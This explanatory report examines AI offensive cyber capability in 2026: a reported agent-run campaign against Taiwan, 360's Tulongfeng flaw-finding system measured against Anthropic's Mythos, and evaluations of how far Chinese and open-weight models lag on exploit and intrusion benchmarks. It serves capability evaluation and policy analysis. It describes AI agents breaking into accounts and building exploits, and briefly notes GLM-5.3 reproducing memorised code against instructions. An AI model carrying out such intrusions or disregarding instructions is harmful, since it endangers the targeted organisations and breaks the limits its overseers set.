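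In August 2026, the Israeli company Dream described a four-day campaign in July that ran up to eight agents at once. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the campaign compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream didn't name the victim, but a person with knowledge of the incident identified it as Taiwan. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry called the attack a hybrid of conventional operations and AI agents, a more cautious description than the headlines about full autonomy. The attackers built their system from two freely available agent programs, neither designed for hacking. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, which draws on Dream's full report, adds that the possible flaws the agents found by reading code led to no confirmed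 break-in, and that the actual break-ins used much more mundane methods. Neither this case nor GTG-1002 is evidence that good organisation made up for a weak model, because GTG-1002 had one of the strongest models of its time and Dream couldn't determine which model the July attackers used.

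## 360's claim to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos

360 became known in China for its antivirus software and later moved into security work for companies and government. At a conference in Beijing on 24 June 2026, its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a system for finding software flaws. He named it Tulongfeng, after a sabre in a martial-arts novel, and called it "China's version of Mythos". A second system, Yitianzhen, automates defence.

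### Zhou's argument

According to 雷峰网's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋 周鸿祎：漏洞发现能力正成为新的战略能力*, a Chinese technology news report, Zhou began by saying that attack and defence had stayed in rough balance for thirty years because only a few top experts and state teams could regularly find valuable flaws. He said AI makes the search fast and cheap, so a great many old flaws will soon be discovered, first by whoever has the better AI.

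He fears this will bring a second "one-way transparency". In the first, foreign hacking groups went undetected in Chinese networks for years, and 360 spent two decades learning to deal with them. The second would come from models like Mythos, because Chinese defenders still rely on a few human analysts. Zhou therefore wants Chinese companies to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone else sees them.

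He also wants a deterrent. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him as arguing that there has never been a nuclear war because both sides had the weapons. The comparison is shaky because a flaw loses most of its value once the software's maker repairs it, whereas a missile still works after the enemy learns of it. When 360 reports a Windows flaw to Microsoft, it gives up a possible weapon and protects American users too. But the case for defence does not depend on the comparison.

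Zhou then conceded that Chinese models are 20–30% behind, but argued that China can't wait for them to catch up. The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report that quotes 360's transcript of the speech, says Zhou declined to copy what he sees as the American recipe of the strongest model, computing power and chips. He compared Mythos to a top-end chip, and his own combination of models, expert knowledge and tools to a complete machine that runs day and night and makes fewer mistakes. He made the same point by contrasting a genius hacker with a professional team, whose members can divide the work and catch each other's errors. He claims that this approach gives Tulongfeng "Mythos-equivalent capabilities".

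Zhou still thinks compute matters. In the same speech, he said that nobody can ever find all the flaws, and that defenders' only way out is to fight computing power with computing power.

The size of the gap that organisation has to make up depends on the test. By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.2, one of the leading Chinese models in June, was 8% behind Anthropic's model on CyberGym and 84% behind on the two-hour version of ExploitGym. A gap of 20–30% could be an average of such results, but it doesn't describe either one well.

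CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports Zhou's claim that Tulongfeng equals Mythos at finding flaws and surpasses it in some respects. But Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploit development, so even if Tulongfeng were clearly better at finding flaws, that wouldn't show that good organisation can replace a strong model in building difficult exploits.

### What Tulongfeng consists of

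徐 (2026), in *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例*, describes 360's system as a security-specialised model and a "swarm" of agents. The model interprets the program's code and logic. The agents map the places an attacker could reach, analyse the code, judge suspected flaws and run tools.

According to CBINEWS, the agents work in stages. They first decide which threats are likely and which parts of the program are most exposed, then follow data from file to file to find flaws. They set up an isolated copy of the program, write an exploit and test it there, so that 360 can call each finding "confirmed" rather than "suspected". Afterwards they review the search to improve the next one. Other published systems divide the work similarly. If Tulongfeng works as described, testing exploits is probably its most valuable step.

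Less is known about the model. 中金在线's *网络空间安全论坛开幕，周鸿祎亮出360"倚天屠龙"最新实战数据* (2026) reports that 360 developed its own security base model and trained it on what the company calls the world's largest collection of real-world security data. 360 may have trained the model from scratch or given extra training to another developer's open-weight model. In the second case, much of Tulongfeng's ability would come from the laboratory that paid for the general training, and 360's approach would depend on Chinese general models continuing to improve.

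360 offers both systems first to members of a partner programme whose name translates roughly as "Shield of Rock". The programme is for operators of critical infrastructure and the suppliers China relies on to replace foreign technology. Its ten founding members include the operating-system makers Kylin and UnionTech, the chip designers Phytium, Hygon and Biren, the database company Dameng and China Mobile's cloud business. Zhou presents the programme as China's answer to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos.

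In July, Gartner's *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险* (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026) warned that only domestic partners could use Tulongfeng, which left other companies in China without access to either Tulongfeng or Mythos. Access may have widened since. In September, 企业家杂志's *周鸿祎：网络安全防御必须从“人海战术”转向“自动驾驶”* (2026) reported that the system had served more than 500 companies, though "served" could mean that 360 ran the searches itself.

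### What a security firm may have that a laboratory lacks

A general AI laboratory can buy chips and hire security experts, but it can't quickly acquire twenty years of malware samples and case records. This archive provides difficult cases to train on and may also include analysts' past verdicts, and a system trained on thousands of false alarms can learn to recognise them. The partner programme could add source code that no foreign laboratory has seen.

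360 also runs a platform that collects reports of security flaws. IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that 360's platform and the industry ministry's own were among 18 that signed a convention in November on how to collect, assess, handle and publish such reports.

China's Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, in force since September 2021, require a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the ministry's platform within two days, which will often be before a fix exists. They also forbid anyone to share details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker.

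So the Chinese state learns early about flaws in products sold in China. It's unclear how much this helps 360, because the products' makers must report flaws to the government, not to private security firms. The regulations give 360 a particular advantage only if officials share the reports with it. The company would then have a steady supply of new, real examples for training and testing, most of which its foreign rivals would lack.

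### Thousands of flaws

360's main evidence is the number of unknown software flaws it claims to have found, which has risen quickly. In April, Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported that Natto Thoughts, a research group that studies Chinese cybersecurity, had analysed the company's claim to have found nearly 1,000 such flaws with an AI agent. The claimed total was 3,432 in June, over 10,000 in early September and over 15,000 by November.

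It is tempting to read these totals as a score. Antipov (2026), in *Qihoo 360*, set 3,432 flaws for Tulongfeng against 6,000 for Mythos. Anthropic itself had spoken in April of "thousands" of major flaws. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, has a public list of its own, with 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Far fewer of the Chinese finds have an outside confirmation or a published identifier, the public reference number for a flaw:

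| Claim | Flaws claimed | Confirmed or numbered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360, June | 3,432 | 105, confirmed by Chinese authorities | 3.1% |
| 360, early September | over 10,000 | 212, "authoritatively verified" | about 2% |
| Z.ai's list | 2,436 | 53, with published identifiers | 2.2% |

The authorities confirmed 105 of 360's 3,432 June findings, but this 3% share means little without knowing how many reports they checked and rejected. The result would be excellent if they had examined only 110 reports, but dreadful if they had examined all 3,432. ABC Color's *Una empresa china afirma haber desarrollado una herramienta similar al Mythos* (2026) notes that Zhou gave no further details about the 105.

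Verifying findings also takes longer than generating them. If the September total includes the June one, 360 added at least 6,500 findings in ten weeks, while the number of verified findings rose by 107. Identifiers are also delayed because they often become public only after a flaw is fixed, so a new list will have few of them even if its findings are good.

Even if every finding were real, the totals would be a poor way to compare systems. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer through an ordinary document matters more than a hundred that crash an obscure tool, yet each adds one to the count. The totals also depend on which software is searched. Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already searched, while a mediocre system run on a few hundred neglected projects might report thousands. Some of 360's Chinese partners may have software that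 outsiders have rarely examined, where flaws would be much easier to find than in Windows.

A company can also raise its count by paying for more searches, or by having experts choose promising code and discard bad reports before they are counted. Zhou's figures for what AI saves vary between reports. 财经网's *周鸿祎亮相全球公共安全合作论坛 提出“以模治模”AI安全治理新路径* (2026) reports his claim that AI makes the search a hundred times faster and cuts its cost to a thousandth. A few days later, 企业家杂志 reported the improvement as several hundred times for both speed and cost. 财经网 labelled its article as company publicity, and many of the other Chinese reports read like publicity too.

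### Checks from outside the company

Acknowledgements from software makers are better evidence than counts of flaws, because a maker has little reason to credit a false report. 环球网's *360发现全球高危漏洞 漏洞挖掘智能体首次披露* reports that Microsoft's security team thanked 360 after its agent found two old flaws. One had been in the core of Windows for nearly five years, and the other had been in Office for eight. The Office flaw carried the highest severity rating and could let an attacker take control when a user opened a common document. Zhou later cited a ten-year-old flaw in Excel as well. In April, 环球网's *360漏洞挖掘智能体最新发现OpenClaw三大漏洞,以AI监管AI守护智能体安全* reported that the makers of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, had fixed and published three more.

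These accounts come from 360's side, but they name specific products and would be risky to invent. They suggest that the company can find serious flaws in code that skilled people have searched for years. They are weaker evidence that the agent found those flaws, since Microsoft can confirm that a flaw is real without knowing who or what found it, and 360 also employs human experts who look for flaws. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* notes that the earlier claim of 1,000 flaws includes flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest, where it's especially hard to separate an agent's work from its team's.

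Two results since the launch look more like evaluations. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports that in October Tulongfeng became the first system to pass an assessment by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The assessment's 12 requirements cover the variety of targets, complexity of tasks, degree of automation and accuracy of findings. Passing is some evidence that the system works, but it doesn't show how Tulongfeng compares with Mythos, and Tulongfeng may have been first partly because 360 applied before others.

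The other result is a claimed 99.4% on CyberGym, or about 1,498 of the 1,507 tasks, which 徐 reports as the top score on its leaderboard. A score this high raises some doubt, because Tulongfeng must have passed most of the tasks whose descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It may have searched very thoroughly, its model may have seen the public flaws in training, or some of its inputs may have passed by triggering a different flaw, as happened with GLM-5.3. Zhou's claim, however, is about finding flaws that nobody has described, which CyberGym's standard task doesn't test.

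### A test that would settle it

To compare Tulongfeng and Mythos fairly, testers would need code that neither system could have seen in training, such as unreleased products or programs written for the test. They should plant some of the flaws so they can count how many each system misses. Both systems would get the same budget and the same hours of expert help, including time spent sorting the results. Reviewers would receive all the reports in one format, without knowing which system produced each one. They would merge duplicates, reject false alarms and grade the rest by severity.

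This would show which system is better, but not whether organisation was the reason. To find that out, the testers would also have to run Mythos in 360's scaffold and 360's model in a simple one. As an invented example, suppose 360's model finds 10 of 100 planted flaws in the simple scaffold and Mythos finds 40. In 360's scaffold, they find 38 and 45. Organisation would then have closed most of the gap, as Zhou says it can. If Mythos instead found 75 in 360's scaffold, the gap would have grown from 30 flaws to 37, and any lead 360's system had over Mythos in a simple scaffold would last only until Anthropic built a comparable system.

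Neither company has much reason to agree to this, and both restrict access to their systems. The 2021 regulations would also stop 360 from sending unpublished flaws in real products to a foreign reviewer, though using code written for the test would largely avoid this.

It would be much easier for 360 to act on its own and let independent reviewers in China check 200 of its 15,000 findings, chosen at random. If 180 held up, the true share of sound findings would probably be between 85% and 94%. This wouldn't show how Tulongfeng compares with Mythos, but it would be far more informative than another total of findings.

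## How far behind the lagging developers are

We can't tell from 360's published results how far Tulongfeng is behind Mythos. The evidence is much better for other Chinese developers' general models, because most are open-weight and outsiders can test them. Testers usually express the gap in months. Their estimates for 2026 range from four to seven months, partly because they count the lag differently.

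### How testers compute a lag

The simplest method is to find the earliest leading model that did about as well as the newer model on the same test, then count the time between their release dates. AISI did this in July 2026. On its narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. On its ranges, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore gives a lag of 4 to 7 months. The two figures come from different kinds of test, so they are not a margin of error.

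The headline also omits DeepSeek V4-Pro's longer lag on The Last Ones range. V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber work even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag there was therefore more than seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them.

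CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, uses a statistical method from the design of school examinations, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model that succeeds half the time on a task would succeed about 91% of the time with 400 more points. A model's lag is how long after the leading American models it reached the same ability. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, a lag of four months, and matched GPT-5.2, from December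 2025, in ability across all subjects, a lag of six months.

This method can compare models that took different tests, but it gives each model only one number. If a developer's models are good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, the number will be an average of the two that depends on how many tasks of each kind the testers included.

How far Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July, was behind depends on the measure. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, slightly more than the 16 that Opus 4.6 had managed, which put it about five months behind. It also completed the whole range once in ten runs, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do in April, and on that measure it was three months behind. On ExploitBench it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which Mythos Preview had also done by April, so the lag there was not yet known in July but would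 be more than three months.

Release dates are also an imperfect guide. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it in April, and Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks for safety testing. The lag between releases may therefore differ from the lag between the laboratories' best in-house models, which outsiders cannot measure.

### The measurements so far

In autumn 2025, the gap was wide even on easy tests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench and GPT-5 solved 74% in CAISI's tests. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By spring 2026, the research firm Lyptus estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks and help from ten security professionals, according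 to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

UK AISI / CAISI tested a later model, Kimi K3, in July and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the American leaders. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leaders' average as 76%. The leaders achieved code execution on about 20 of the 41 flaws and reached step 28.5 of 32 on The Last Ones. UK AISI / CAISI did not give the lag in months, and they warn that their overall estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than their estimates for other models because they based it on ExploitBench alone.

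GLM-5.3 followed in August and has had the most outside testing. CAISI estimates that it lags by around four months, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 from a somewhat different set.

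*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Two weeks after Anthropic published these results, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

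| Tester | Model | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | open-weight models of January to September 2025 | internal tests | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | open models | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | level with Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | level with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, Opus 4.5 on ranges | 4–7 months |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench 32% against 76%; code execution on 0 of 41 flaws against 20; step 17 against 28.5 | not given |
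| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | most capable open-weight model for cyber work | about 4 months |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 50 full exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview | not given |
| Irregular, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 3 of 13 scenarios, against 9 of 10 for Astra on another set | not given |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | best open-weight model on the index | 6–7 months |

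AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 this made little difference, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. None of these estimates covers developers in lagging countries other than China. Japan's Sakana AI has claimed that its Fugu Ultra, a system that coordinates several models, matches Mythos Preview. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, that claim is about engineering, science and reasoning tests, not hacking.

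### Four months or seven

CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3, released in mid-August, lags by four months, while Lee and Barry estimate six to seven. The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, it lags by about four months. If it falls slightly short, the last leading model it clearly equals may be Opus 4.6, from February, which makes the lag about six months. A small difference in score can therefore add two months to the lag.

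The evidence places GLM-5.3 somewhere between those two models, and closer to Mythos Preview on exploits. Kumari reports that in a private Anthropic test of exploit building, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's flow of execution in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. On ExploitBench's milestones, Z.ai reports a score of 54.4% for its own GLM-5.3, and CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Z.ai and CAISI used somewhat different set-ups, so the closeness of their scores is only rough support for Anthropic's result.

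Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it argues that GLM-5.3's open release is dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". However, the comparison is also poor advertising for Anthropic, because it implies that a free model is nearly as good as one the company had withheld. CAISI's separate estimate also agrees with the result.

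The small number of flaws tested is a better reason for caution. The 410 attempts covered only 41 flaws, presumably with ten attempts each, so fifty successes could come from as few as five flaws. Two models with nearly equal totals might therefore differ considerably in how many flaws they can exploit, and that number matters more than the total to an attacker who can retry in private. All of the flaws are also public, so some successes may rely on memorised code. In other tests, Irregular caught GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory even though it had been told not to.

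### The gap by kind of work

The lag is shortest for finding flaws. GLM-5.3's tiny lead on CyberGym is weak evidence of this, but other tests support it. The security company Semgrep tested models on a common kind of web flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may open a particular record. SC Media reports that GLM-5.2, with only a bare prompt, scored 39%, and the best Claude model, running in Claude Code, scored 37%. The score combines the share of real flaws that the model finds with the share of its reports that are correct, so a model can't do well by reporting everything. Both scores are low and the two-point lead is small, but GLM-5.2 plainly wasn't months behind at finding this kind of flaw.

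*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the AI security testing company Hacktron, reports a test that does more to rule out memorised answers. They ran eight models, one at a time, in Hacktron's own scaffold. Each searched a small web application, without internet access, for 15 flaws that the application's maintainers had fixed. Every fix became public after the models' training data ended. The open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones, but narrowly. Hacktron would like to depend less on American models that may refuse security work, so it may be inclined to see the gap as small.

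Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used open-weight models from the Chinese developer Z.ai to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Other entrants could use Claude and GPT. The result is close to what Zhou says is possible, since a good system built on a somewhat weaker model came first. But this is only one contest, and Tenzai may have won because of its staff, budget or scaffold as much as because the choice of model hardly matters.

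The gap is mid-sized on self-contained challenges. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 39%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 48%, Mythos Preview at 66% and GPT-5.5 at 71%.

Exploit development was the widest gap until August. In July, Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, told SC Media that Mythos stood out for turning a hunch into a working exploit at scale, not for detection, and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that." Later that month, Kimi K3 failed on all 41 ExploitBench flaws, which supported his claim. GLM-5.3's 50 successes came only weeks afterwards. If Z.ai's account of the model is right, GLM-5.3 gained this ability from one round of post-training, while Kimi K3 lacked it despite having 2.8 trillion parameters.

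GLM-5.3's exploits also work outside benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which the model turned Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests, researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several new flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and used them to build an exploit that could read files on the victim's computer. People chose the targets and guided that work, so it is weaker evidence about what the model can do alone.

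For long intrusions, the gap was still wide in the autumn. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives a rough history of results on CyScenarioBench, its suite of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero. Closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026, GLM-5.2 still had none in June, and in July Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to record one. So open-weight models reached a first success perhaps half a year or less after closed models. But a first success is a low bar, and GLM-5.3's 3 out of 13 scenarios is far below Astra's 9 out of 10. The scenarios would have to differ greatly in difficulty to explain the whole difference between those scores.

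On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, Kimi K3 made some progress but solved none of the challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from about the same time, solved 34.

Irregular thinks the remaining gap has more to do with reliability than with knowledge of security: keeping a long operation coherent, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a confirmed result. If so, that is somewhat encouraging for 360's side, because planners, shared notes and verifiers are meant to provide this reliability. Irregular's results don't show that they can provide enough of it, and a planner running on an unreliable model may itself lose track of the operation.

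### April's model and the current leader

When people say that a Chinese model has matched Mythos, they usually mean the version Anthropic announced in April. That version was no longer the leader when GLM-5.3 came out. SC Media notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed it on ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra came out a few weeks after GLM-5.3 and moved the frontier much further.

The right comparison depends on the question. A bank that wants to know what an ordinary criminal can now do should compare GLM-5.3 with April's Mythos Preview, because Astra's existence hasn't made the bank's software any safer. A government that wants to know whether China has caught up should compare GLM-5.3 with Astra, and by that measure China clearly hasn't.

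The choice of test can hide this movement. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to track the gap over several years with a single set of benchmarks, because "Every benchmark is a product of a particular era." On Cybench, for example, DeepSeek's V4 Flash came within eight points of GPT-5.5 when there was no cap on cost, so anyone following only Cybench would conclude that DeepSeek had almost caught up. By then the leaders had moved on to browser exploits and whole networks, which Cybench doesn't include.

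### Whether testers get less out of unfamiliar models

Western testers have spent years adjusting prompts and scaffolds to Claude and GPT, so an unfamiliar Chinese model may do worse in their tests than in its developer's. If so, part of the measured lag comes from the testers' inexperience with the model, and AISI accepts this about its own results.

CAISI took more care over this. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it got the same results. It also found that the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a special prompt from Z.ai. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, warns that some companies that host open models run them in a degraded form, which may inflate the gap in tests that rely on those companies.

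An effect of 5–10% could easily change the estimated lag by a month or two when models are close together, but it couldn't raise Kimi K3's score from 32% to 76%. Z.ai presumably knows how to get the best out of its own model, but it found GLM-5.3 more than 20 points behind Anthropic's model on ExploitBench. Unfamiliarity can't explain that gap, because Z.ai is probably less familiar with Anthropic's model than with its own.

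Other errors make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers train on material that resembles or contains the public tests. CAISI's figures fit this. GLM-5.2 was 14 points behind Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, and 38 points behind on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language. PortBench may instead be harder and so leave more room for a difference. Still, AISI's tasks and ranges are mostly private, and it found its longest lags on the ranges.

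Closed models are sometimes harder to test properly than open ones. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent groups could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's safeguards could substitute a weaker model under the same name. A tester who didn't notice the substitution would underrate Anthropic and underestimate how far other developers lag behind it. CAISI and AISI avoid most of this problem because the American companies give them versions with the outer safeguards switched off.

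The token budget may matter more than any of these. Lyptus measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. At the pace of progress Lyptus found, models would otherwise take about ten months to improve that much, which is longer than the entire lag. Comparisons at one small budget can therefore miss a large difference if one model uses extra tokens much better than the other. For example, GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones, but a test that stopped before step 11 would have shown no gap between it and Opus 4.6.

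### Why a shorter lag need not mean a smaller gap

AISI's finding that the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 sounds like catching up. But a lag measures time, and how much ability separates two models also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If the length of task that the leaders can complete doubles at a steady rate, then their tasks are longer than the followers' by a factor of:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

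AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubled about every 8 months, and later put the doubling time at 4.7 months. At the slower pace, the leaders could complete tasks 2^(10 ÷ 8), or about 2.4, times as long as a developer 10 months behind could. If that developer cut its lag to 6 months while the leaders sped up to one doubling every 4.7 months, the ratio would be 2^(6 ÷ 4.7), or again about 2.4, so the gap in task length would be about the same.

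Applying the formula to AISI's ranges gives a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4 for the older lags and 1.8 to 2.8 for the newer ones. On this measure, the gap may not have narrowed and could have grown slightly. In Lyptus's figures, the lag and the doubling time are both 5.7 months, so the factor is two.

These factors are rough because the formula treats progress as smooth, and the jump with Mythos Preview was sudden. A model that can do tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous. The shorter lag still matters to defenders. AISI describes the lag as their time to prepare before others can use the same ability without the same safeguards, so they have lost some of that time whether or not the followers have gained on the leaders.

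The lag for AI in general is not clearly shrinking either. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, compared with its estimate of about three months in October 2025. GLM-5.3's cyber lag on Epoch AI's index is longer than both, which suggests that the lagging developers are relatively weak at hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in cyber work and six months behind in general. The two groups give weight to different tests, and neither result is enough to show that China is especially weak or especially strong at hacking.

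### Forecasts of a Chinese Mythos

SC Media reported in July that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3 arrived in less than six months, even if that period is counted from April. It very nearly counts as Mythos-class in exploit development, but the public results are too limited to judge it on long intrusions, since Irregular compared it with Astra and not with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is also only one model, while the forecast was for many companies, although OpenAI had caught up with the first Mythos Preview within weeks.

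*China's AI runs on American chips*, a recent overview by 80,000 Hours, puts China's best models six and a half months behind in general and says China is expected to match Claude Mythos "within months". That forecast had roughly come true by August for exploits against known browser flaws.

Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, described GLM-5.3 at its launch as "built to code" and "ready for cyber defense", KrASIA reports. The coding claim has some independent support, because GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of hard software projects. The cyber defense claim is plausible, given how well Chinese models find flaws. Neither implies that the model can run a long attack as well as the leading American models.

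If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra, a September release, between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would reproduce the jumps seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since reproduced most of the Mythos Preview jump on one benchmark, which makes the projection more believable. FrontierCyber would be a good test of it, because Astra solved 86 of the challenges there and the most recent open-weight model with a published result solved none.

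## Chips and training compute

An open-weight model can match GPT-6 Astra by spring 2027 only if Chinese developers keep getting enough computing power. In November 2026 the United States moved to cut off much of the computing they rent abroad. How much this slows their offensive cyber work depends on which part of that work runs short of chips.

### Where a shortage hurts

Training a base model requires more chips in one place than any other stage of development. Thousands of processors work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so scattered machines are a poor substitute for one large cluster. A developer without such a cluster has to train a smaller model, use less text or wait longer. Leading Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia hardware for this stage, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times.

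Reinforcement learning works better on a mix of chips, because its many attempts can run on separate machines, but the compute it needs has grown sharply. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will use 55% by late 2026. The share for general training is expected to fall from 67% to 7% over the same period.

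General training still takes a lot of compute, despite its smaller share. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If the combined total grew only that much, 7% of the new total would be nearly twice as much compute as 67% of the old one. A follower can begin reinforcement learning on an existing model with fairly little compute, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but it can't match the amount the leaders now use for reinforcement learning.

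Running many agents also takes chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. In mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would accept, to free chips for training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July.

An attacker needs far less computing power than a chatbot with millions of users. GLM-5.2's advertised price is about $46 for a 100-million-token run, so a thousand such runs would cost about $46,000. China's stock of chips also suits this work relatively well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. The H20 is slow at training but arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to stop 360 from running a large team of agents, but it could well limit the model those agents run on.

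### How much compute each side has

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. The unit ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. The last row is ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese users combined, including chips they rent abroad.

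| User | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| All of China | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

OpenAI alone had more than 60% as much compute as all of China, where Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and many others share the total.

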